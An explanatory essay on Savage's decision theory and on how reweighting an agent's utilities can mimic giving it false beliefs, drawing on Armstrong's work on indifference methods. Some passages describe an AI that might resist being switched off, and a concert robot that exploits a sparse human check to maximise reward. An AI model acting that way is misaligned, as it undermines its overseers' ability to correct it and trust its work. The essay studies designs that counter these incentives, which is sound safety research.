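# When Changing an Agent's Goals Is Equivalent to Giving It False Beliefs

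## How an agent's choices combine probability and value

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it lacks some of the relevant facts. Under the standard rule, expected utility maximisation, the agent multiplies how good an option would be in each possible situation by how probable it thinks that situation is, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Because the rule multiplies probability by value, an agent that thinks a situation less likely can make the same choices as an agent that cares less about what happens in it. Changing an agent's goals may therefore make it behave as if it had a false belief, even though its beliefs have not changed.

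### States, acts and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage (1972) defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event as a set of states. For example, a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve of them. An outcome, which Savage called a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the agent. An act is an option, and Savage identified each act with the outcome it would yield in each state, so two options that yield the same outcome in every state count as one act.

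Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage listed the outcomes but gave no numbers. For illustration, the table adds a probability of 0.8 that the egg is good and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the cook values it.

| Act | Egg is good (0.8) | Egg is rotten (0.2) | Expected utility |
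|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet: 10 | No omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost: 7 | Five-egg omelet: 8 | 7.2 |

The last column comes from the expected utility formula. Write P(s) for the probability of state s, f(s) for the outcome that act f yields in that state, and u for utility. Then

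EU(f) = P(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) · u(f(s₂)) + …

with one term for each state. For the saucer this gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, the highest of the three, so the cook reaches for a saucer. With these utilities the bowl becomes the better choice once the probability of a good egg passes 7/8.

The scheme can also handle uncertainty about an act's consequences. Suppose the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage put that uncertainty into the states, which makes four of them, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet. A whole plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast", can count as a single act, so the formula also covers an agent that acts over many steps. States are restricted, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes them as features of the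 world over which the agent has no control. A smoker who is deciding whether to quit cannot treat "I live to eighty" as a state, since quitting alters its probability.

### Evidence

An agent that learns something should revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If e is the observation, the new probability of a state s is

P(s | e) = P(e | s) · P(s) / P(e)

The new probability of a state is its old probability times the probability of the observation in that state, divided by the overall probability of the observation. Suppose the cook first drops the egg into water, knowing that good eggs sink nine times in ten and rotten ones three times in ten. The egg sinks. The overall probability of sinking was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, so the probability that the egg is good rises from 0.8 to 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92. This is above 7/8, so the cook now uses the bowl, with the same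 tastes as before.

This rule cannot raise a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A cook who starts out certain that the egg is not rotten therefore stays certain after any observation that seemed possible beforehand.

### What the utility numbers mean

The utility of 10 for a six-egg omelet depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Replacing every utility u in the table with 4u + 1 changes the three totals to 33, 35.4 and 29.8, and the saucer still ranks first. Any positive multiplier a and any constant b would also preserve the order of the acts, because the probabilities add up to one and each act's expected utility therefore becomes a · EU + b.

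The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty degrees Celsius is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale, which is a convention. The zero and the unit of utility are conventions too, but ratios of differences in utility stay the same on every scale. In the table, for example, the step from a ruined omelet to a five-egg one is always four times the step from a five-egg omelet to a six-egg one.

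Multiplying an agent's utility by the same positive factor in every state doesn't change its choices, but multiplying it in only some states can.

### Reading beliefs off bets

The formula normally derives choices from beliefs and tastes. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage instead worked out a person's beliefs from their choices, because they wanted to ground probability in behaviour. Savage thought that just asking people which of two events they find more probable was a poor method, because their answers might have nothing to do with how they act when something is at stake.

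In de Finetti's version, if someone will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, their probability of rain is 0.3. But people do not value money evenly, and as Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, the method suits only a risk-neutral person, who values each extra dollar as much as the last.

Ramsey had already found a way round this in 1926, by measuring utility and probability together. He began with an event N that the person does not care about in itself, such as the number of stars being even. Suppose the person is indifferent between a gamble that gives the better prize if N and the worse prize if not, and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. If the person maximises expected utility, N must have probability 1/2. We can then assign utility 0 to the worse prize and 1 to the better one. Any reward the person finds exactly as good as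 the gamble on N has utility 1/2, and a reward exactly as good as an even gamble between that one and the worse prize has utility 1/4. Repeating this step makes the scale as fine as needed.

With utilities in hand, the probability of any other event X follows from one more indifference. Find a sure reward that the person likes exactly as much as a gamble on X. Then

P(X) = (u(sure reward) − u(prize if not X)) / (u(prize if X) − u(prize if not X))

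Suppose someone is indifferent between the reward worth 1/4 and a gamble that pays the better prize if X happens and the worse prize otherwise. That person gives X a probability of 1/4. The method requires an event like N and a reward at every point where the procedure calls for one. It also relies on choices that most people never face, so its data are dispositions to choose rather than observed choices.

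Savage assumed less at the outset. In his example, a person is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter offers the person a dollar for picking an egg that proves good, and promises in any case to exchange both eggs for two that are certainly good. Savage concluded that a person who stakes the dollar on the brown egg thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. Without the exchange, a bad egg could spoil breakfast, and a dollar might be worth more or less to someone whose breakfast was spoiled. The choice would then depend on that difference as well as on the person's beliefs.

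Savage used comparisons of this sort to prove a theorem about people whose preferences among acts satisfy a short list of conditions, most of them requirements of consistency. For any such person, there is a probability function and a utility function for which the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function once its zero and unit are fixed. Readers took this to mean that a person's choices, if consistent enough, determine exactly what that person believes. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the economist David Kreps, who called the theorem "the crowning glory of choice theory", and explains that it seemed to give the whole Bayesian account of belief a secure basis in behaviour.

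### The assumption behind the unique probability

The probability is unique only if utility depends on the outcome alone, not on the state in which it occurs. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the same outcome is worth more in one state than in another. This is not irrational, and insurance economists routinely assume that money is worth a different amount to people when they are ill. Savage's conditions rule out some forms of state-dependent utility but allow others, and Baccelli stresses that the person's choices cannot show whether utility depends on the outcome alone.

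An example from Baccelli's earlier paper shows how badly a bet can mislead an observer about someone's beliefs. An outsider wants to know who will win an election in a distant country and consults a local expert. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she considers his victory such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. If she can choose between a bet that pays a million dollars if he wins and one that pays a dollar if he loses, she takes the second, because she cares about money only if he loses. If the outsider assumes that she values money equally either way, he will conclude that she thinks the candidate's victory is impossible.

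Savage knew of cases in which a thing's value seems to depend on the state of the world, and he handled them by describing outcomes more fully. Someone buying for a picnic may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, then reverse that preference on learning there will be no water nearby. Savage replied that the outcomes are a swim with friends, or an afternoon on a shadeless beach holding a new racket while the friends swim, rather than the suit and the racket themselves. Those outcomes keep their value in whichever state they occur.

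This seems right for picnics, but it makes Savage's theorem require preferences about impossible acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the person must have preferences about an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. For the election expert, the corresponding bet would pay "a million dollars, with the candidate defeated" if he has won. Nobody can offer her that bet, so nobody can use it to separate what she believes from what she wants.

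### Changing the goal or changing the belief

The same obstacle that makes an agent's beliefs hard to measure is useful to someone trying to shape its behaviour. Here, the designer is the person who changes the agent and then judges the result by the original utility function and the best available probabilities. The designer has to compare two interventions, since they can replace only the agent's utility function or only its probabilities.

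Suppose first that the cook still correctly gives the egg a 0.8 chance of being good but no longer cares what happens if it is rotten, so every utility in the "rotten" column is zero. The totals for bowl, saucer and bin are then 8.0, 7.2 and 5.6. Now suppose instead that the cook has the original tastes but is wrongly certain that the egg is good. The totals are then 10, 9 and 7. Each total in the first case is 0.8 times its counterpart in the second. Multiplying everything by 0.8 only changes the unit, so the two cooks rank these three acts, and any others, in the same order. Both break the egg straight into the bowl.

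A goal change multiplies the utility in each state by a factor called the weight. Here the weight was one if the egg was good and zero if it was rotten. Intermediate weights have the same effect as milder errors, and a general formula converts between weights and errors.

A designer might want an agent to act on something false so that it doesn't resist being switched off. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off may have a reason to stop them, since it can do nothing more for its goal once it is off. If it acts as though nobody will ever use the switch, it has no reason to spend effort on preventing its use.

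Giving the program the false belief would serve the same purpose, but it would also affect every other calculation that uses that belief, and operators who wanted the program's estimate of the chance of a shutdown would get a wrong number. Changing the goal leaves the estimate intact but still changes the behaviour, which can produce bad results by the original utility, as it does for the cook one time in five.

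So the designer first needs to know which false belief a proposed goal change imitates, and then whether the match is exact. Some goal changes correspond to no belief at all. For example, no belief about eggs would make a cook with ordinary tastes act like one who prefers a ruined omelet whenever the egg is rotten. The designer can then ask what the changed agent will bet on, what it will give up to get information, and which events it will try to cause or prevent.

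## Converting a goal change into a belief change, and back

The cook who stops caring about rotten eggs makes the same choices as a cook who is certain the egg is good. A short derivation gives the matching belief for any set of weights. It works for any number of states and acts, provided the acts cannot influence which state occurs.

### From a goal to a belief

Write p(s) for the agent's probability of state s and u(x) for its original utility of outcome x. In state s, the designer replaces u(x) with

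w(s) · u(x) + b(s)

where w(s) is the weight, which is positive or zero, and b(s) is a bonus or penalty that the agent gets in that state whatever it does. An act f then has the expected utility

p(s₁) · [w(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + b(s₁)] + p(s₂) · [w(s₂) · u(f(s₂)) + b(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the bonuses gives B = p(s₁) · b(s₁) + p(s₂) · b(s₂) + … The act f does not appear in B, so B adds the same amount to every act's total and cannot change how the acts rank. If the cook got five extra points whenever the egg was rotten, all three totals would rise by 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the cook would still choose the saucer.

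The remaining terms have the form p(s) · w(s) · u(f(s)). They would make up an ordinary expected utility if the products p(s) · w(s) were probabilities, but those products need not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

q(s) = p(s) · w(s) / Z

The changed agent's expected utility for f is Z · EU_q(f) + B, where EU_q(f) is the expected utility of f for an agent with the original utility function and the belief q. Since Z is positive, the two agents rank all acts in the same order. The effective probability of s is q(s), which an observer would infer from the changed agent's choices by assuming that its utility does not depend on the state.

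Suppose the cook cares half as much as before about what happens if the egg is rotten. The products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a good egg and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for a rotten one, so Z is 0.9. The effective probability of a good egg is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, just above the 7/8 at which the bowl becomes the better choice. The changed cook's totals for bowl, saucer and bin are 8.0, 7.9 and 6.4, so the cook breaks the egg into the bowl.

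Only the ratios between weights matter. For any two states s and t to which the changed agent gives some effective probability,

q(s) / q(t) = [p(s) / p(t)] × [w(s) / w(t)]

and weights of 2 and 1 therefore have the same effect as weights of 1 and 1/2. If the weight is zero in every state the agent considers possible, Z is zero too. The agent is then indifferent among all acts, and there is no particular belief for it to imitate.

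### From a belief to a goal

A designer may instead start with the false belief and look for a goal change that imitates it. To make an agent with belief p act as if it had belief q, set

w(s) = q(s) / p(s)

and leave out the bonuses. Each product p(s) · w(s) is then simply q(s), so Z is one and the two agents' totals are equal as well as their rankings. For example, a designer who wants a more careful cook might have the cook act as if half of all eggs were rotten. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the egg is good and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it is rotten. The bowl now scores 5, the saucer 8 and the bin 7.5.

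The formula is undefined when p(s) is zero and q(s) is positive, because it requires dividing by zero. If the cook is certain that the egg is good, the value of every outcome with a rotten egg is multiplied by zero, so no weight can make those outcomes affect the total. A goal change can therefore make an agent ignore a state it considers possible, but cannot make it prepare for one it has ruled out.

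This conversion is routine in finance. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out that professional traders often model financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, because this simplifies the mathematics. Suppose the chance of a crash is 0.1 and a dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a crash as at other times. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a dollar gives 0.2 for a crash and 0.9 for no crash. Traders can then value every dollar equally if they set the chance of a crash to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Economists call such numbers risk-neutral probabilities, and the traders know that 0.18 is not the real frequency of crashes.

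### Doubling the odds

In *Utility vs Probability*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) worked out the case of a single event X that an AI system cannot affect. The designer wants the system to act as if the odds of X (the probability that X happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) were twice the system's own estimate.

Armstrong compared two acts at a time. Let G be how much better the first act is than the second if X happens, and H how much better it is if X does not happen. For an agent that believes in the doubled odds, the overall advantage of the first act is

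[2 · P(X) · G + P(not X) · H] / [2 · P(X) + P(not X)]

For an agent with accurate beliefs whose utility counts double whenever X happens, it is

2 · P(X) · G + P(not X) · H

The second expression is the first without its denominator. The denominator is positive and the same for every pair of acts, so both agents always prefer the same act.

For example, suppose P(X) is 0.2 and the agent can either accept a gamble worth 3 if X happens and −1 if it doesn't, or refuse it and get 0. The odds of X are 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3.

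| Agent | Probability of X | Utility if X | Utility if not X | Expected utility of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Doubled odds | 1/3 | 3 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Doubled utility in X | 0.2 | 6 | −1 | +0.4 |

The original agent refuses, while the other two accept, and their totals differ by a factor of Z = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Doubling the utility raises the effective probability from 0.2 to 1/3, rather than doubling it to 0.4. If P(X) were 0.6, the same weight would raise it only to 0.75.

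Armstrong showed that the result holds wherever the utility scale has its zero, even though doubling a utility of 0 changes nothing and doubling a utility of 10 adds 10. If we add 10 to every utility in the example, accepting gives 13 or 9 and refusing gives 10 either way. With utilities doubled in X, accepting is worth 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 9 = 12.4 and refusing is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. The difference is still 0.4, because moving the zero only adds a bonus in X that the agent gets whichever act it picks. The zero does matter if the agent can change the probability of X, because the bonus then gives it a reason to make X more likely.

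One reader was reminded of Neyman–Pearson theory, a method for choosing between two statistical hypotheses, and expected problems when there are more than two possible actions. Armstrong replied that the new utility function is defined without reference to actions, so the number of actions makes no difference.

### When new evidence arrives

The match still holds after the agent learns something. Given an observation e, Bayes' rule multiplies p(s) by P(e | s). For the agent with the changed goal, the product for each state becomes

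P(e | s) · p(s) · w(s)

apart from a divisor common to all states. The agent with the false belief started from q(s), which is p(s) · w(s) / Z, and multiplies it by the same P(e | s). The two sets of numbers stay in proportion however many observations follow.

In the doubled-odds example, suppose both agents see evidence that is three times as likely if X is false as if it is true. The agent with accurate beliefs moves from odds of 1:4 on X to 1:12 (a probability of 1/13), and the agent with the false belief moves from 1:2 to 1:6 (a probability of 1/7). The gamble is now worth 6 × 1/13 − 12/13 = −0.46 to the first agent and 3 × 1/7 − 6/7 = −0.43 to the second, so both refuse it. Z has fallen from 1.2 to 14/13, or about 1.08, but at any one moment it is the same for every act.

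A weight thus enters the calculation exactly as P(e | s) does. Doubling an agent's utility in worlds where X is true has the same effect on its choices as showing it evidence that is twice as likely if X is true as if X is false. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the usual way to make X more probable is to multiply the probability of every world in which X is true, which is also what evidence for X does.

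A coin toss can look like an exception. A designer who wants an agent to act as if the next toss had a 2/3 chance of landing heads could convince it that the coin is lopsided. If the agent then examines the coin and finds it balanced, it will go back to 1/2. If the designer instead doubles the agent's utility whenever the toss lands heads, the agent will keep acting on 2/3 even after examining the coin.

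The two interventions differ because they correspond to different false beliefs. Doubling utility in every state where the coin lands heads also doubles it in those where the coin is fair, so it has the same effect as believing that even a fair coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads this time. Evidence about the coin's shape does not count against that belief, but seeing the toss land tails does, and it ends the distortion for both kinds of agent.

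Another apparent exception comes from matching only the expected number of lives saved. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires who switch their donations from a malaria charity to AI safety research. April has come to think the research is 10% likely to succeed, and counts success as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks it is only 0.001% likely to succeed, but now cares about future generations and counts success as saving 100 trillion lives. For both, the expected number of lives saved is 1 billion, so they make the same donation.

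A reader of that post applied the same trade to a start-up. A founder with a 10% chance of making $9 billion might find it more comfortable to imagine a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. Suppose the founder then gets good news that is twice as likely if the start-up will succeed as if it will fail. The realistic 10% rises to about 18%, for an expected profit of $1.64 billion. The imagined 90% rises only to about 95%, for an expected profit of $0.95 billion. Matching the realistic estimate would take a probability of 164%. The reader concluded that someone with the wrong probabilities can no longer use evidence in the same way.

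The conversion formula shows where the founders differ. To act as if the chance of success were 90% while believing it is 10%, a founder must weight success by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and failure by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. These weights must apply to everything the founder could have in those states, including the proceeds from selling the company. Z is 1 before the news. Afterwards it is 19/11, or about 1.73, which is exactly the ratio of $1.64 billion to $0.95 billion. So for a founder with weighted goals, the totals differ only by a change of unit.

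If a buyer offers $1.2 billion for the company, the comfortable founder sells, because 0.95 is less than 1.2. A founder with accurate beliefs and properly weighted goals also sells, valuing the offer at 1.73 × 1.2 = 2.07 and carrying on at 1.64. The realistic founder, who has an ordinary view of money, compares 1.64 with 1.2 and keeps the company. The reader was therefore right about real founders, who would rescale the start-up's profits but not the alternatives. April and Autumn would also make different choices for this reason. News that doubled the odds of success would raise April's estimate to about 1.8 billion lives and Autumn's to 2 billion, so only April would prefer a rival project worth 1.9 billion.

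### Acting as if an event were impossible

In the most extreme case, the weight is zero and the agent shows effective disbelief, which means it acts as if an event were impossible while assigning it a positive probability. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proved a version of the equivalence for this case that covers agents that act over many steps and learn as they go.

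An agent certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that is unsure how the coin will land but receives the same reward on heads whatever it bets, because its bet only matters if the coin lands tails.

The theorem needs some notation. A history h is a complete record of what the agent observes and does. A policy π is a rule for choosing each action in light of the record so far. The reward R(h) plays the part of utility, and I(h) is 1 if the event D happened in history h and 0 if it did not. The authors call D unriggable if, at every point, the probability of D is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there on. Their Theorem 13 states that if D is unriggable, an agent that maximises R and acts as if D were impossible behaves in the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that maximises

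R′(h) = c · I(h) + (1 − I(h)) · R(h)

where c is any constant. The new reward is c if D happens and the old reward if it doesn't.

The proof begins with the agent that disbelieves in D. At some point in its life, with a record hₜ behind it, this agent strikes out every continuation in which D happens and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Its expected reward from policy π is

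V(π) = S(π) / P(not D | hₜ)

where S(π) is the sum, over all complete histories without D, of the history's probability under π times its reward R. Dividing by P(not D | hₜ) does the rescaling. Because D is unriggable, this divisor does not depend on π.

The agent with accurate beliefs and the new reward gets c in every history where D happens and R in the others. Its expected reward is

V′(π) = c · P(D | hₜ) + S(π)

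and since S(π) equals P(not D | hₜ) · V(π),

V′(π) = c · P(D | hₜ) + P(not D | hₜ) · V(π)

Neither probability depends on the policy. The first term is a constant, like B in the general formula, and P(not D | hₜ) is a positive multiplier, like Z, so any policy that maximises V also maximises V′. This holds as long as the agent, given the record so far, assigns some probability to D not happening. Once the agent is certain of D, the multiplier is zero and every policy scores c.

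Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent's model of the world is correct. If it isn't, they say, the designer should carry out these methods in the agent's model. The theorem concerns what the agent calculates, so an agent that wrongly thinks it can influence D does not meet the condition.

Their example is a robot that works at a concert. At the door it decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband, and later it earns a point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can guess a visitor's age group correctly from their looks two times in three. It can also ask for identification, but loses a point each time it does. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any wrong wristband and takes a point from the robot for each one. The robot's best policy is to give everybody a wristband, which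 earns it 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.5 for giving wristbands only to people who look like adults.

The designer can fix this by setting the reward to zero whenever the human does not check. The robot still knows that a check has a 1% chance, but it now acts as if every visitor will face one. If a checked visitor looks like an adult, giving a wristband earns a point two times in three and loses one otherwise, averaging 1/3. Refusing averages 0, because the robot loses a point at the check for wrongly refusing an adult but regains it at the bar. If the visitor looks too young, giving a wristband averages −1/3 and refusing again averages 0. Asking for identification is worse in both cases. So the robot gives wristbands only to visitors it thinks are adults, even though the human doesn't check 99% of visitors.

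### The argument over safety

Armstrong proposed changing goals because he thought it "dangerous to give an AI false beliefs", partly because the beliefs might not be stable. A commenter objected that the two methods give identical results, at least for beliefs about things the agent's behaviour does not affect, and asked for a situation where the outcomes would differ.

Armstrong first pointed to probabilities at or near zero. An agent that concludes it is in an impossible world seemed to him more dangerous than one that concludes it can make its world neither better nor worse. He then admitted that his real reason was that every suggestion he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail, so changing the goal "felt safer". The commenter objected that if changing the goal avoided some failure of false beliefs, that failure would be a case where the two methods differ, and Armstrong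 had not produced one. Without such a case, the commenter wrote, "at best you are obfuscating the problem".

Armstrong later raised a more specific worry about consistency. A belief about one event is tied to beliefs about many others, so a designer who changes one probability has to adjust the rest. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.15 to rain with wind and 0.05 to rain without wind, so that rain has a probability of 0.2. Raising the probability of rain to 1/3 without changing the other two makes the probabilities inconsistent. Changing the utility function can't cause this problem, because it leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

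Changing beliefs state by state also avoids it. If we double the probability of every state with rain and then divide all probabilities by 1.2, rain with wind becomes 0.25 and rain without wind about 0.083, which add up to 1/3. The commenter gave this answer, and Armstrong had already granted that changing the agent's starting probabilities might be equivalent to changing its utility. He still thought that changing probabilities involved many choices and changing utilities did not. But a designer can also give different weights to rain with wind and rain without it when changing utilities, so both involve equally many choices.

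The commenter had the stronger argument about behaviour. An agent that does harm because of a false belief will do the same harm if its goals are instead changed to imitate that belief exactly. The parts of Armstrong's case that still hold concern how hard each change is to make without error, and what happens when the agent meets something it has treated as impossible. Another reader recalled a broader claim from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*, that probabilities and costs form a single whole and any division between them is arbitrary. That is right for predicting choices, but the agent with the false belief and the agent with the changed goals would still report different probabilities to their operators.

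### When utility depends only on final outcomes

So far, the designer could make utility depend directly on the state. Another commenter, who had been planning to write up much the same idea as Armstrong's, worked out what happens when utility can depend only on final outcomes. In this model, the agent makes an observation and then chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The probability of each outcome depends on the action and the state.

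The matrix M has a row for each state and a column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that state under action 1 minus its probability under action 0. The expected gain from choosing action 1 instead of action 0 in a state is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the utility of its outcome. Mu is the list of these gains, and p∗Mu is the same list with each gain multiplied by the probability of its state.

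This list settles everything the agent will do. After an observation e, the agent prefers action 1 if

P(e | s₁) · p(s₁) · Mu(s₁) + P(e | s₂) · p(s₂) · Mu(s₂) + …

is positive, and the agent's beliefs and goals enter only through the products p(s) · Mu(s). Two agents with the same list choose alike after any observation, even if one has a higher probability and the other a larger gain. The same goes for two agents whose lists differ only by a positive factor.

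Suppose, then, that an agent has belief p, and the designer wants a new utility function u′ that makes it act like an agent with belief q and utility u. It is enough that in every state

p(s) · Mu′(s) = q(s) · Mu(s)

If p(s) is zero, the left side is zero for any u′, so the right side must also be zero. This means that either q(s) is zero or the two actions are equally good in that state. The agent must therefore give nonzero probability to every state that is possible under the imitated belief and where the choice matters. It can also give nonzero probability to states that are impossible under that belief, because the designer can make the gain there zero. Division by zero put the same limit on the weights, but without the exception for states where the two actions are equally good.

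The designer also needs enough outcomes. Suppose an agent can bet on rain or on dry weather, with the same prize for either bet. It thinks rain has a probability of 0.2, and the designer wants it to act as if the probability were 1/3. If the only outcomes are "prize" and "no prize", changing how much the agent wants the prize scales the stakes of both bets equally, so the agent still bets as if the odds of rain were 1 to 4. With three outcomes, "prize in the rain", "prize in dry weather" and "no prize", the designer can assign utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The entries of p∗Mu′ are then 0.4 for rain and −0.8 for dry weather. Their magnitudes are in the ratio 1 to 2, the same ratio that a belief of 1/3 would produce.

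More generally, the designer has one equation to satisfy for each state and one utility to choose for each outcome. Adding the same constant to all the utilities has no effect, so there is one fewer useful choice than there are outcomes. Imitating any belief the designer might want therefore takes at least one more outcome than there are states. Having more states than outcomes leaves too few utilities to adjust, contrary to the commenter's view that it would make a solution exist in most practical cases. Describing outcomes more finely, as with the prize in the rain, makes the conversion possible by adding utilities to adjust.

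The commenter also considered starting with a changed utility function and looking for a matching belief. This fails if the old and new utilities favour different actions in some state that the agent considers possible, since a probability can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss. The same obstacle applies to a worry another reader raised under *Utility vs Probability*. Someone convinced that there is only one right thing to value might use the conversion to describe everybody with other values as pursuing that thing under false beliefs, and then try to correct them. Armstrong answered that this would not be easy, because one would have to redefine the entire universe to describe an agent that maximises some complicated utility as one that minimises it.

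## Telling which goal changes a belief can reproduce

No false belief can reproduce a goal change that reverses a preference. False beliefs also cannot reproduce some goal changes that leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The third and fourth postulates of Savage's theorem can reveal both kinds of change.

### Savage's third and fourth postulates

Write x ≽ y if the agent likes getting x in every state at least as much as getting y in every state, and x ≻ y if it likes x strictly more. Write (x if E, else h) for the act that yields x if event E happens and whatever act h yields if it doesn't. The third postulate, P3, covers any outcomes x and y, any act h and any event E that is not null:

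x ≽ y exactly when (x if E, else h) ≽ (y if E, else h)

Under the postulate, learning that E has happened cannot reverse, create or remove a preference between two outcomes, unless E is a null event, in which the agent is indifferent among all outcomes. Baccelli compares the postulate to a rule that every voter in a group must share the group's preferences, with the states as voters.

The fourth postulate, P4, concerns bets. Take any two events E and F, a better prize x with a worse one y, and another such pair x′ and y′. Then

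(x if E, else y) ≽ (x if F, else y) exactly when (x′ if E, else y′) ≽ (x′ if F, else y′)

So changing the prizes never changes which event the agent would rather bet on. Savage thought it would be unreasonable for the man with the two eggs to switch his bet because the prize had fallen from a dollar to a penny. He admitted that people might not bother to think carefully for a penny, and set the problem aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

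Baccelli objects that P4 is a condition for the measurement to work, not a requirement of rationality. Under P4, a person must have the same attitude to risk whatever happens, but people can reasonably become more careful after a misfortune.

### Four versions of Mr Smith

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in 1971. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), published as an appendix to an essay by the economist Jacques Drèze, sketches the case of Mr Smith, whose wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her.

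Baccelli developed the case in four versions. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his professional opinion of her chances of surviving an operation, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome with prizes of up to $100. If she lives, the utility of x dollars to him is x. The versions differ in what money is worth to him if she dies.

| Husband | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | Postulate that fails | Effective probability that she dies |
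|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 | Depends on the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | P3 | None |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Neither | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Neither | 1/3 |

If his wife died, the cautious husband would give up his ambitious projects without her support, and his utility function would flatten as the sums grew. Baccelli compares a bet on her death, which has probability 0.5, with a bet on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second bet and seems to think her death is the less likely event. For a prize of $9, the values are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he prefers the bet on her death and seems to think it is the more likely event.

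No single belief fits both choices. If we assume a dollar is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies, his bets for $100 imply a probability of 1/11 that she will die, because the ratio of 100 to √100 is 10 to 1. His bets for $9 imply 1/4, and his bets for $1 imply 1/2, which is what he actually believes.

If the ascetic husband's wife died, he would turn to prayer and money would be a burden to him. He prefers a dollar to nothing overall, since 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 is positive, but he prefers nothing to a dollar if she dies, which violates P3. A bet that pays $1 if she dies is worth −1/3 to him, so he prefers a bet on an impossible event, which is worth 0. On Savage's reading, he therefore thinks his wife's death is less likely than an impossible event. The conversion formula fails in the same way, since a weight of −1 on her death gives "probabilities" of 2 that she lives and −1 that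 she dies.

The ascetic husband's bets still satisfy P4, because for him the size of the prize only scales the stakes and never changes which event he would rather bet on. Baccelli used this example to show that someone can satisfy P4 while violating P3, so a designer has to check both. Decision theorists had often described P3 as a weak form of independence from the state and P4 as a strong form, which wrongly suggests that anyone who satisfies P4 also satisfies P3.

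The devastated husband would not care about money at all if his wife died, just as the election expert would not care about it if the candidate she opposes won. He satisfies all of Savage's postulates, and his effective probability that his wife will die is zero. Any bet that pays more if she lives looks good to him, however much he would lose if she died.

Her death is a null event for this husband, and Baccelli distinguishes two reasons why an event can be null. It is cognitively null if the agent gives it probability zero, and conatively null if the agent thinks it possible but is indifferent to everything that could happen in it. Savage treated null events as "virtually impossible" unless every event is null, which he took to mean that the person doesn't care what happens. He added a postulate to rule that case out. Baccelli points out that a person may also not care what happens in just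 one event, and none of Savage's postulates rules that out.

The downhearted husband thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, and he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she lives and 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 if she dies. Dividing by their sum gives effective probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. He is indifferent, for example, between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies, just like someone who values every dollar equally and thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die. If his wife inferred his opinion from such choices and adopted it, she would think the operation safer than he does.

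### Rescaling, reshaping and reversing

A belief can reproduce the goal change of either the downhearted or the devastated husband because his utility in the bad event is still the old utility multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. The conversion formula covers every change of this form as long as no weight is negative. If the states are held fixed, it also covers every goal change that a belief can reproduce.

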